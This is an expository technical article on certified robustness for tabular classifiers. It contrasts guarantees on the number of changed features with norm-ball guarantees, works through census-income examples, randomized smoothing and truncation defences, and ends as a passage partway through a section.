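# Certified robustness for tabular models: guarantees on the number of changed features and how they differ from norm-ball guarantees

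## What does it mean to certify a prediction on a row of tabular data?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same when someone alters its input within stated limits. A classifier assigns each input to one of a few classes. Researchers developed much of the theory on images, where the usual limit is a small total change to the pixels. Banks, hospitals and public offices mostly hold tables, in which each row is a person, a payment or a patient, and each column, or feature, records one fact about it. Because the columns mix units and categories, a limit on how many features an attacker changes often suits a table better than a limit on the total size of the changes.

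A standard example is census data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds 48,842 rows that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 census database, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each row has 14 features. The University of Toronto's notes, *The Adult dataset*, count six of them as numerical and eight as categorical, meaning that their values are unordered labels, and put the share of people above the $50,000 line at 23.93%. The first row in Hugging Face's *uci adult income*, a copy of the data, describes a man who earned $50,000 or less:

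| Numerical features | Categorical features |
|---|---|
| age 39; census weight 77,516; years-of-education code 13; capital gain 2,174; capital loss 0; hours per week 40 | employer: state government; education: bachelor's degree; marital status: never married; occupation: clerical; relationship: not in family; race: white; sex: male; native country: United States |

Many people who work with tabular data use tree ensembles. A decision tree sends each row down a series of splits, each on one feature, and a tree ensemble combines many trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote. A split on a number depends only on which side of a threshold the number falls, so features in different units, such as dollars and years, don't need a common scale. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with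 neural networks on 45 datasets and found that the tree-based models performed better on tables of around 10,000 rows. It attributed the gap to uninformative features, irregular relationships between the features and the answer, and the way neural networks can lose the meaning of individual columns.

That lead has since shrunk. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker et al., 2025) found that the best neural networks match or beat boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) when both are carefully tuned and ensembled. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) ran models with default settings on 1,815 datasets and compared the best score from each family. Boosted trees won on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on 34.5%. Trees were much faster than neural networks and did relatively well on datasets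 with skewed features, such as capital gain in the Adult data, which is zero for most people and above $14,000 for a few.

### One change that flips a prediction

A hypothetical model has three decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump outputs a number, and the model predicts "above $50,000" if the sum is positive.

| Split | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain above $7,000? | +1.5 | −0.2 |
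| Married? | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Managerial or professional occupation? | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The man in the first row gets "no" three times, so his score is −0.2 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −1.2 and the prediction is correct. Suppose he applies for a loan, the lender uses this model to check his income, and he reports a capital gain of $7,500 instead of $2,174. Changing this one feature out of 14 raises his score to 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.5 and flips the prediction.

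This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input at prediction time but not the model, rather than a poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Categorical features are just as exposed, and a small change has little meaning for them, since a move from clerical to managerial work is as small as any other change of occupation. According to *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), one of the standing difficulties of tabular data is that the smallest possible change to a categorical or binary feature can reverse a prediction.

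### Threat models and certificates

Whether the loan applicant can succeed depends on what he is able to change. A threat model fixes this as a set: for each row x it gives the set S(x) of all altered rows that the attacker may submit. A certificate for a classifier f at x is then a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

A prediction is certified only relative to a stated set of allowed changes, because the guarantee must hold for every row in that set. Suppose the applicant can move his capital gain by at most $1,000 and can change nothing else. The three-stump model's prediction on his row is then certified, because no value between $1,174 and $3,174 crosses the $7,000 threshold, so the score stays at −1.2. If he can instead set any one feature to any value, no certificate can exist, because a capital gain of $7,500 changes the prediction.

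A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction on a row will not change under the allowed changes to the row, even if that prediction is wrong.

Testing a model against attacks gives weaker evidence than a certificate. Suppose an auditor tries all 13 other occupations in the Adult data on this row, and then all six other marital statuses. The score never rises above −0.1, so all 19 attacks fail. The auditor would still be wrong to report that the prediction is robust to a change in one feature, because changing the capital gain, which nobody tried, can flip it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences for image classifiers that had looked sound in tests, and that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

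A certificate gives a lower bound on how many features must change to alter a prediction, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, so the two complement each other. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) built a classifier of handwritten digits for which the median certificate covered any change to 8 pixels, while the attack they ran against it needed a median of 31. The median number of pixels needed to alter a prediction lies between these two figures. The gap may come partly from a weak attack and partly from a loose certificate.

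A verifier is sound if every prediction it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete, as Cohen and colleagues note, so a prediction that such a method fails to certify may still be robust.

### Two ways to measure a change

Most threat models allow every change up to a certain size, which raises the question of how to measure size. Suppose an attacker raises the man's age by 3, leaves his capital gain alone and lowers his weekly hours by 4. The vector of changes is δ = (3, 0, −4), and there are four common ways to turn it into one number:

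- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = 4.
- The L0 count is the number of entries that are not zero: ‖δ‖₀ = 2.

The L0 count is not strictly a norm, because if the attacker doubles every change, the three norms double but the count stays at 2. Levine and Feizi define it as the number of positions at which two inputs differ, so it needs no subtraction and works for an occupation as well as for an age.

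Each measure gives rise to a threat model and so to a type of certificate. With d for the number of features, the two kinds of guarantee are:

| | Feature-count certificate | Norm-ball certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most r of the d features | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| How many features may change | At most r, and the attacker chooses which | All d |
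| How far a feature may move | To any value the column allows | Only as far as the total budget ε permits |
| An allowed change to the Adult row | r = 1: capital gain from 2,174 to 99,999 | p = ∞, ε = 1: every numerical feature up or down by 1 |

The certified radius of a row is the largest r or ε for which a certificate holds on that row. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for an arbitrary distance between inputs, so the radius means the same thing in both columns of the table, which differ only in the distance they use.

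### Gaussian randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a simple way to get L2-norm certificates from almost any classifier. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Several methods that certify predictions against a number of changed features use the same logic.

For the Adult row, we could rescale the six numerical features so that each has a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, and hold the eight categorical features fixed. We then make many copies of the row and add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each numerical feature of each copy. We run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on every copy and take the majority vote. This whole procedure defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

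Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. With two classes and p above one half, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any shift of the input whose L2 norm is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The reasoning runs like this. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and if an attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud keeps its shape and moves by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. To find out how much it can change, one looks for the worst possible base classifier: among all those that give the majority answer with probability p around x, the one that gives it least often around x + δ. A variant of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result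 about statistical tests, shows that this worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the probability of the majority answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At worst, a shift of length 0.5 lowers the vote to 61%, and a shift of length 0.64 lowers it to an even split. If one standard deviation of age is 14 years, this radius covers a change of nearly nine years in age with everything else unchanged, or smaller changes spread over all six numerical features. The guarantee does not cover changes to occupation or the other categorical features, because the smoothing never altered them.

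The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a tree ensemble or a neural network of any size. It is also tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger L2 radius from p and σ alone. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the added noise also hides more of the information in the input. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

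Nobody can compute p exactly for a large model, so it is estimated from a finite number of copies, and the estimate can be too high by chance. The certificate therefore replaces p with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true p exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for "$50,000 or less" and α is 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.87, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. With 100,000 copies and the same 90% vote, the radius is about 0.63.

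The guarantee from sampling is therefore probabilistic. Sampling may produce a wrong certificate, with probability at most α, but a correct certificate covers every allowed change. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001. At large radii, adding more copies increases the certified radius only slowly. Even if the model gives the same answer for every copy, certifying a radius of 4σ at that confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies.

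### Scores for a whole test set

A certified radius describes one row. To judge a classifier one needs a summary over many, and here the correctness of the answers comes back in. Suppose a classifier has feature-count certificates on five invented test rows:

| Row | Prediction correct? | Certified radius r |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 |
| B | yes | 2 |
| C | yes | 1 |
| D | yes | 0 |
| E | no | 3 |

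Certified accuracy at a stated radius is the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and certifies at that radius or more. In this example, it is 80% at r = 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy, 60% at r = 1 (rows A, B and C), 40% at r = 2, and 20% at r = 3 (row A only). Row E never counts, whatever its certified radius, because the model misclassifies it. The same measure applies to norm balls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, choosing the best σ for each radius.

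Median certified robustness summarizes the curve as one number, the largest radius that at least half of the test rows reach. In the example it is 1, because 60% of the rows reach 1 and only 40% reach 2. Levine and Feizi assign a misclassified input a radius of minus infinity. If the misclassified row E were counted at its certified radius of 3 instead, the median would be 2.

A classifier that is wrong on more than half of its inputs thus has a median of minus infinity, whatever it certifies on the others. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives an example with a classifier built on LightGBM, a library for boosted trees. The classifier has a median of 1 at a setting where it is right on 52.90% of the test inputs, and a median of minus infinity at a setting where it is right on 47.10%. Its median is 0 at its most accurate setting, where it is right on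 88.05%, and 3 at a setting where it is right on 65.53%.

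## How does a guarantee on the number of changed features relate to a norm ball?

In general, neither guarantee implies the other, because a norm-ball certificate doesn't cover large changes to a single feature and a feature-count certificate doesn't cover tiny changes to all features at once. If the feature values have known limits or a smallest possible step, one kind of certificate can be converted into the other, but the resulting guarantee is usually weaker.

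### The shapes of the two sets

If we keep only two features of the man in the Adult data, his age and his weekly hours, his row is the point (39, 40). The L2 ball of radius 5 around this point is a disc. The count set for r = 1 is a cross made of two infinite lines, one where only the age varies and one where only the hours vary. The cross includes the point (39, 90), which is far outside the disc. It excludes (40, 41), which is inside the disc, because both features have changed.

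An attacker who may change r of d features can choose them in "d choose r" ways, which is d!/(r!(d − r)!). Each choice gives a flat piece with r dimensions, on which the chosen features take any value and the others keep their original values. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the count set as the union of these pieces, which all pass through the original row. For the 14 columns of the Adult data, there are 14 lines at r = 1, 91 planes at r = 2, and 2,002 five-dimensional pieces at r = 5. The number of pieces grows quickly with d, reaching about 2.4 × 10¹² for an image of 28 × 28 pixels at r = 5 (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*).

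The norm ball contains changes in every direction, up to distance ε. The set of inputs that differ from the original in at most r of the d features allows those features to change by any amount within the domain. When r < d, this set has zero volume, and a small random change to every feature gives a point outside it.

Every Lp ball with p ≥ 1 is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The count set is not convex. At r = 1, the attacker may submit (59, 40) or (39, 60), but not their midpoint, (49, 50), because it changes both features.

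### Why convex relaxations struggle

Many neural network verifiers use a linear function of the input as a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the predicted class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. If the minimum of this function over the allowed changes is positive, the prediction cannot change. But a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The verifier therefore has to prove robustness on the whole hull, even if the attacker can reach only a small part of it.

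Without limits on the values, the hull of the count set is the entire space, even at r = 1. Any target row can be written as x + (δ₁, …, δ_d). For each feature i, changing only that feature of x by d times δᵢ gives a row in the count set, and the average of these d rows is the target row. In the two-feature example, (49, 50) is the average of (59, 40) and (39, 60). A verifier that used the hull would therefore have to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every possible row, which no useful classifier does.

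The hull shrinks if each feature has a lowest and a highest value, so that the domain is a box. Each changed feature's share is the size of its change divided by the room available in that direction. For example, a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 and now stands at 0.8 has a share of one half if it falls to 0.4 or rises to 0.9. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the hull consists of all rows in the box whose shares add up to at most r. It looks like an L1 ball stretched by a different amount on each side and then cut off by the box. At r = 1, the hull still contains rows in which two features each have a share of one half, although the attacker cannot submit these rows.

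Their volume formula implies that this hull fills only 1/d! of the domain at r = 1, which is one part in 24 for four features and about one part in 87 billion for 14. Enclosing the count set in a box would be simpler, but the box would be the whole domain because any single feature can go to either of its limits.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also give a fast way to find the exact minimum of a linear function over the count set. They compute the largest drop that changing each feature alone could cause, and subtract the r largest drops from the function's value at the original row. Chiang et al. and Xu et al. had used the same idea in 2020 for inputs between 0 and 1.

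The rule is exact for a linear function, but neural networks aren't linear, and the linear bounds become loose when any pixel may take any value. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the rule on eight image classifiers, allowing one changed pixel and using the first 100 test images for each. An exact verifier had already established which images were robust. On one fully connected network for handwritten digits, the linear bounds certified 94 of the 97 robust images. They certified none of the 94 robust images on a large convolutional network for the same digits, and none on the three networks for clothing and colour photographs.

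A verifier can get around this by checking the set of inputs with at most r changed features in pieces. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes how to do this for images. For each set of r pixels, the verifier checks the neighbourhood in which those pixels vary freely and all others stay fixed. If the pixel values are bounded, each neighbourhood is a box, so a guarantee for up to r changes among d features is equivalent to "d choose r" box guarantees, each on r features. A table with 14 columns needs 91 of them at r = 2. For images, the verifier saves work by letting larger groups of pixels vary, since robustness to any change in a group implies robustness to changes in any part of it. For example, three groups of three features cover all six pairs among four features.

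Deng and colleagues divide the set more flexibly, by how many of the changed pixels lie outside a chosen group. At r = 5, they tested 740 correctly classified images with no known attack of that size and verified 641 of them, with half an hour per image. The strongest earlier method verified 375. At r = 6 their verification rate fell from 87% to 57%, so the number of changed pixels at which verification becomes impractical has risen but remains small.

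### From a norm radius to a feature count

Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1. Then no feature can move by more than 1. If an attacker changes r features, the squared changes add up to at most r, and so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √r.

An L2 certificate of radius ε covers every such change as long as √r ≤ ε. It therefore certifies ε² features, rounded down. The same argument works for the other norms:

| Norm-ball certificate of radius ε | Number of features it certifies if all values lie in [0, 1] |
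|---|---|
| L1 | ε, rounded down |
| L2 | ε², rounded down |
| L∞ | none if ε is below 1; all d if ε is 1 or more |

The L∞ row is useless in practice. A single feature can change by as much as 1, so the radius must be at least 1. An L∞ ball of that radius contains the whole domain, so only a constant classifier is robust on it.

Converting an L2 radius also gives a weak guarantee on the number of changed features. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.64² is 0.41, so the certificate doesn't cover a full-range change to even one feature. Certifying one feature requires a radius above 1, which takes a vote of more than 97.7%. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies vote the same way, the radius at α = 0.001 is about 3.8σ, or 1.9, which converts to three features. A larger σ would raise this figure, but noise with a standard deviation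 of 0.5 already obscures most of the information in a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

In colour images each pixel has three values, so changing r pixels can move the image by up to √(3r). *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls certificates converted in this way suboptimal, and in its experiments certificates computed directly for the number of changed features did far better.

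If any feature has no limit, an L2 certificate of finite radius can't be converted into a guarantee for even one changed feature, because an attacker can change the unlimited feature by more than the radius.

Wide limits are almost as bad. If one standard deviation of capital gain is about $7,500, then raising the man's capital gain from $2,174 to $99,999 moves his row by 13 standard deviations. With 100,000 noisy copies, a Gaussian certificate would need a σ of about 3.4 standard deviations to cover that move, and the copies would look like almost anyone in the dataset.

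### From a feature count to a norm radius

On continuous data, a feature-count certificate with r below d gives no positive norm radius, because every ball around the input contains rows in which all d features have changed slightly. For example, if each feature moves by ε/(2√d), the L2 norm of the change is ε/2, so the row is inside the L2 ball of radius ε. But all d features have changed, so the certificate does not apply.

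The gap can be real, not just a weakness of the proof. Consider a model with three stumps, each of which votes yes if its own feature is above 0.5, and a row with values (0.501, 0.501, 0.501). The vote is 3 to 0. Changing any one feature leaves at least two yes votes, so the row has a count radius of 1. But if two features each fall by 0.001, the prediction flips, and the L2 norm of this change is only 0.0014. Moving the row closer to the thresholds makes this distance arbitrarily small while the count radius stays at 1. A model with a good feature-count certificate may therefore still change its answer because two databases round every column slightly differently.

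A certificate for up to r changed features also gives an L2 certificate if every change has a minimum size. Suppose all features are whole numbers, such as age in years, so that any change is at least 1. If more than r features change, the squared changes add up to at least r + 1. Every row at an L2 distance below √(r + 1) therefore differs in at most r features, and the certificate covers it. For example, a certificate for three features covers all changes with an L2 norm below 2. More generally, the radius is s√(r + 1), where s is the smallest step in any column. If one column records dollars and cents, s is 0.01, and a certificate for three features gives a radius of 0.02.

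When every feature is 0 or 1, a guarantee on the number of changed features is equivalent to an L1 or L2 norm-ball guarantee. Each changed feature moves by exactly 1, so the L1 norm of the change equals the number of changed features, and the L2 norm equals the square root of that number. The features counted here are the 0/1 columns. One-hot encoding writes one categorical feature as several such columns, so changing a person's occupation changes two of them.

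### A linear score with four features

A small example shows where the L2 conversion loses strength. A lender scores applicants on four features between 0 and 1 with the formula

0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.2x₄

and approves anyone whose score is above 0.33. An applicant with the row (0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.93, so the margin is 0.6.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change δ lowers a linear score by at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, where w is the weight vector. In this example, ‖w‖₂ = √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04) = √0.54 ≈ 0.735, so the L2 radius is 0.6/0.735 ≈ 0.82. Since 0.82² ≈ 0.67 is less than 1, the conversion certifies zero features.

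The direct calculation uses the largest drop that each feature can cause. As all the weights are positive, the worst change sets a feature to 0:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| x₄ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

One changed feature lowers the score by at most 0.40, which is less than the margin of 0.6. Two changed features can lower it by 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68, which exceeds the margin, so the count radius is exactly 1.

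Using the row's actual position improves the conversion a little. The rule of ε² features assumes that a feature might move by a full 1, but no feature in this row can move by more than 0.8. This is just below the L2 radius of 0.82, so the refined conversion also certifies one feature. If the margin were 0.5, the L2 radius would be 0.68 and even the refined conversion would certify zero features, while the direct calculation would still certify one.

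The loss arises because the L2 certificate guards against a different attacker. The successful attack with the smallest L2 norm lowers all four features in proportion to their weights, by 0.56, 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. An attacker who can change at most two features instead sets x₁ and x₂ to zero, a change with an L2 norm of 1.06. The L2 radius has to be smaller than the norm of the four-feature attack, even though the two-feature attacker could not carry it out.

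An L1 certificate is a better starting point here. The smallest successful L1 attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, so the L1 radius is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which converts to one feature. For larger r, converting from L1 also becomes loose, because it assumes that several features could each do as much damage as the worst one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found the same weakness in the stretched L1 ball when it is not cut off by the box. Its volume is almost equal to that of the hull when d is large, but the bound it gives is r times the largest drop. For two features in the example, that is 0.80 rather than 0.68, so with a margin of 0.7 the exact rule would certify two features and the stretched ball only one.

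### Why each feature's influence needs a limit

Suppose x₁ in the lender's formula has no lower limit. An applicant who lowers it by slightly more than 1.2 loses more than 0.6 points and falls below the threshold. A larger margin doesn't help, since a change of just over m/|wᵢ| in the harmful direction always lowers the score by more than a margin of m. One unbounded feature with a nonzero weight therefore forces the count radius of every row to 0. Removing the limit leaves the L2 radius in the example at 0.82.

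Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied attacks that change a limited number of features when the rows of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Without an attacker, the best classifier for such data is linear, and it often remains linear against attackers limited by an Lp norm with p ≥ 1. But if an attacker can set a single feature to any value, no linear classifier does better than random guessing.

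Many ordinary neural networks share some of this weakness because they are piecewise linear. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue from the geometry of feature counts that changing roughly m inputs can usually make a network with m classes predict a chosen wrong class, however deep the network. For a digit classifier with ten classes, that would be about ten of 784 pixels.

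Delgosha and colleagues proposed truncation as a remedy. Their classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the r largest and r smallest products, and adds up the rest. In the lender's example the products are 0.40, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.10. With r = 1, the classifier discards 0.40 and 0.10, so the truncated score is 0.43. Suppose an attacker sets x₁ to minus one million. Its product is now the smallest and 0.28 is the largest, so the classifier discards both and the score becomes 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. No change to a single feature can push the score below 0.25 or above 0.68. If the lender approves everyone with a truncated score above 0.2, this applicant has a count radius of at least 1, even though an attacker can change a feature by any amount.

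Truncation also discards uncorrupted information, so the four features now contribute two products instead of four. In general, the truncated score of the attacked row differs from the ordinary score of the original row by at most 8r times the largest product in the original row. This error is small when many features each contribute a little, and large when a few features provide most of the evidence. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) extends truncation to the fully connected layers of neural networks and combines it with adversarial training (training on attacked examples).

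Tree ensembles limit a feature's influence in another way. In the three-stump income model, the capital-gain stump contributes either +1.5 or −0.2, so even a gain of a billion dollars moves the score by no more than 1.7. That is still enough to change the prediction for the man in the Adult data, whose score is 1.2 below the threshold. If the model's builder reduced the +1.5 to +0.8, capital gain could move the score by at most 1.0, marital status by 1.1 and occupation by 0.8. No single feature could then close the 1.2 gap, so his row would have a count radius of 1.

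Voting also limits the effect of each feature. Hammoudeh and Lowd train each submodel in an ensemble on a separate group of features, so a changed feature can alter at most one vote. Model builders can also clip extreme values before they reach the model, which bounds a feature that was unbounded. All of these designs make a feature-count certificate possible by capping how much one feature can change the output, and the certificate is useful if that cap is small compared with the margin.

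### Changes of units and logarithms

The changes that a norm radius covers depend on the units of the columns. Raising the man's age by 3 years and lowering his weekly hours by 4 has an L2 norm of 5. If the table records age in months, the same change is (36, −4), and its norm is 36.2. A radius of 5 covers a five-year change in age in the original table but only a five-month change in the new one. Changing the man's age and hours counts as two changed features in both tables.

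Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, use this property to rescale their data freely. Any transformation that acts on each feature separately and never maps two different values to the same one also preserves the number of changed features, because two rows differ in a feature afterwards exactly when they differed in it before. An attacker with r changes can therefore reach the same rows, written in new units. If the model is adjusted to give the same answers in those units, every count radius stays the same.

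Logarithms are a common example, because incomes and payments often have a few very large values. Suppose an analyst replaces capital gain g by log(1 + g) and obtains a certificate for changes of up to 0.5 in this column. In dollars, the certificate covers very different ranges for different people:

| Capital gain | Range covered by a radius of 0.5 on the log scale |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0 to $0.65 |
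| $2,174 | about $1,318 to $3,585 |
| $14,000 | about $8,491 to $23,083 |

For the majority with no capital gain, the certificate covers a change of only 65 cents. On the original scale, a radius of $1,000 would cover a $1,000 change for everyone. Either scale is valid, but a norm radius means little unless the analyst also states the scaling.

Some transformations merge values, for instance when a model receives age bands instead of ages. A change within a band then has no effect, so changing r raw features changes at most r banded features. A certificate for r banded features therefore also holds for r raw features.

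Using a norm requires deciding how many dollars of capital gain count as much as one year of age. Counting features avoids this decision by treating all changes alike. The drawback of this invariance is that a one-dollar correction uses as much of the budget as an invented gain of $97,825.

### A ceiling on count radii

However good the model and the method of certification, count radii cannot grow without limit. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to two rows x and y, and that the rows differ in h features. Then their count radii satisfy

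r(x) + r(y) < h.

Suppose the radii add up to h or more. We can then build a hybrid row from x by replacing r(x) of the differing features with their values in y, or all h of them if r(x) is larger than h. The hybrid differs from x in at most r(x) features, so the certificate for x guarantees that it has x's label. It differs from y in the remaining h − r(x) features or in none. Either number is at most r(y), so the certificate for y guarantees that the hybrid also has y's label. This is impossible because x and y have different labels, so the radii must add up to less than h.

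In a table with 14 columns, two rows can differ in at most 14 features, so if the model labels them differently, their radii add up to at most 13. The radii can be 6 and 7, or 13 and 0, but not 7 and 7. Real rows often agree in many columns, which lowers this limit. Suppose a woman and a man in the Adult data differ only in sex, occupation and capital gain, and the model puts them on different sides of the $50,000 line. Their radii then add up to at most 2. Auditors can use this limit to check certification software. If the reported radii of two rows with different labels add up to at least the number of features in which the rows differ, at least one of the certificates is wrong.

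For a 28 × 28 image, h can be as large as 784, so two images with different labels could in principle both have a radius of 391. The actual limit is lower for handwritten digits because they share much of their blank background. If two digits differ in 200 pixels, they can both have a radius of up to 99, which is still far above the median certificate of 8 pixels that Levine and Feizi reported. The limit therefore hardly matters for images, but in a table with a dozen columns it may rule out a radius of 3 or 4 for many rows.

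Similarly, the norm radii of two rows with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between the rows. But a count distance can never exceed the number of columns.

The ceiling applies only to rows with different labels, so a classifier can avoid it by giving every row the same label. A classifier that always predicts "$50,000 or less" never changes its answer, so every row has a count radius of 14. Its certified accuracy on the Adult data is about 76% at every radius, which is the share of people who earn $50,000 or less. Any certified accuracy on an unbalanced table therefore needs to be compared with the share of the largest class. In a milder form of the same trade-off, a fraud detector could have large radii on payments it flags and small ones on payments it lets through. A bank may want this, since few people try to make an honest payment look fraudulent.

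Theoretical work suggests that typical radii are often much smaller than half the number of columns. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) draws on concentration of measure, which implies that if the features are statistically independent, the number of features that must change to move a typical row into any large group of rows grows only in proportion to √d, where d is the number of columns. So if a classifier gives each label to a sizeable share of the rows, the count radius of most rows can be at most on the order of √d. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) uses the same phenomenon to derive impossibility results for any set of independent features.

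Delgosha and colleagues also found a sharp threshold at √d, where d is the number of features. In their model, the features are independent, and each carries a little evidence about the label, with less per feature as d grows. If the number of features that the attacker may change grows more slowly than √d, a truncated classifier eventually does as well as the best classifier would without an attacker. If that number grows faster, no classifier beats guessing.

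For 784 pixels √d is 28, and for 14 columns it is 3.7. These figures are order-of-magnitude guides, not limits for any particular dataset, because the results describe growth as d becomes large and assume independence. In the Adult data, columns such as marital status and relationship are far from independent, and a few strong features, such as capital gain, may provide much of the evidence.

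## What counts as one feature when columns are mixed, encoded or derived?

A guarantee for r features depends on how the table divides facts into features. An analyst can store the same person from the Adult data in 14 columns or 105. This choice changes both count radii and norm radii, even though the attacker can still do the same things.

### One category in several columns

Neural networks and linear models need numbers as inputs, so analysts usually convert categorical features by one-hot encoding. The eight categorical features of the Adult data have 99 possible values in total, so they become 99 columns of zeros and ones. The six numerical features bring the total to 105 columns. Below, "attribute" means a field in the original table, such as occupation, and "column" means one of the numbers the model receives.

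If the man in the first row changes his occupation from clerical to managerial, the clerical column falls from 1 to 0 and the managerial column rises from 0 to 1. The size of this change depends on the measure:

| Measure | One category change | k category changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes changed | 1 | k |
| Columns changed | 2 | 2k |
| L1 norm | 2 | 2k |
| L2 norm | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √(2k) |
| L∞ norm | 1 | 1 |

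A certificate for one column therefore doesn't cover a change of occupation. Suppose a model's score for this man is −0.6, a 1 in the clerical column contributes −0.3, and a 1 in the managerial column contributes +0.5. If no other column can move the score by more than 0.5, no change to a single column flips the prediction. But a move from clerical to managerial work changes both columns and raises the score by 0.8, to +0.2, which flips the prediction. In general, a certificate for *r* columns covers *a* category changes and *b* numerical changes together if 2*a* + *b* ≤ *r*.

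Counting columns instead of attributes also makes radii look larger. The woman and the man who get different predictions differ only in sex, occupation and capital gain, so their radii in attributes add up to at most 2. After one-hot encoding, their rows differ in five columns, and the limit rises to 4.

Some analysts drop one column per attribute, because the remaining columns determine it. The number of changed columns then depends on which category they drop. If they drop the clerical column, a move from clerical to managerial work changes one column, while a move from sales to managerial work still changes two.

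With norms, the encoding determines how large a category change is relative to a numeric one. A change of occupation in one-hot columns has an L2 norm of √2. If age is standardized and its standard deviation is 14 years, a change of nearly 20 years in age has the same norm. The radius of 0.64 from the earlier Gaussian example is too small to cover any category change. Dividing the one-hot columns by √2 would reduce the norm of each category change to 1, but the same noise would then make the categories harder to tell apart.

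Even when every column is 0 or 1, converting an L2 certificate into a number of changed features gives a much weaker guarantee than certifying that number directly. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) certified one model of black-and-white digits both ways. The average certificate covered 3.5 changed pixels when they counted changes directly and 1.8 when they converted an L2 certificate from Gaussian smoothing.

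A certificate can also count attributes regardless of how they are encoded. Lee and colleagues note that their method applies to any fixed-length sequence of tokens from a discrete set, and a row of categorical attributes has that form. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, give each categorical feature a single stump with a separate output for every category. For each attribute, they compute the most harm that any replacement category could do, then add up the r largest values. An occupation attribute with 14 possible values therefore counts as one feature.

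### Pixels and colour channels

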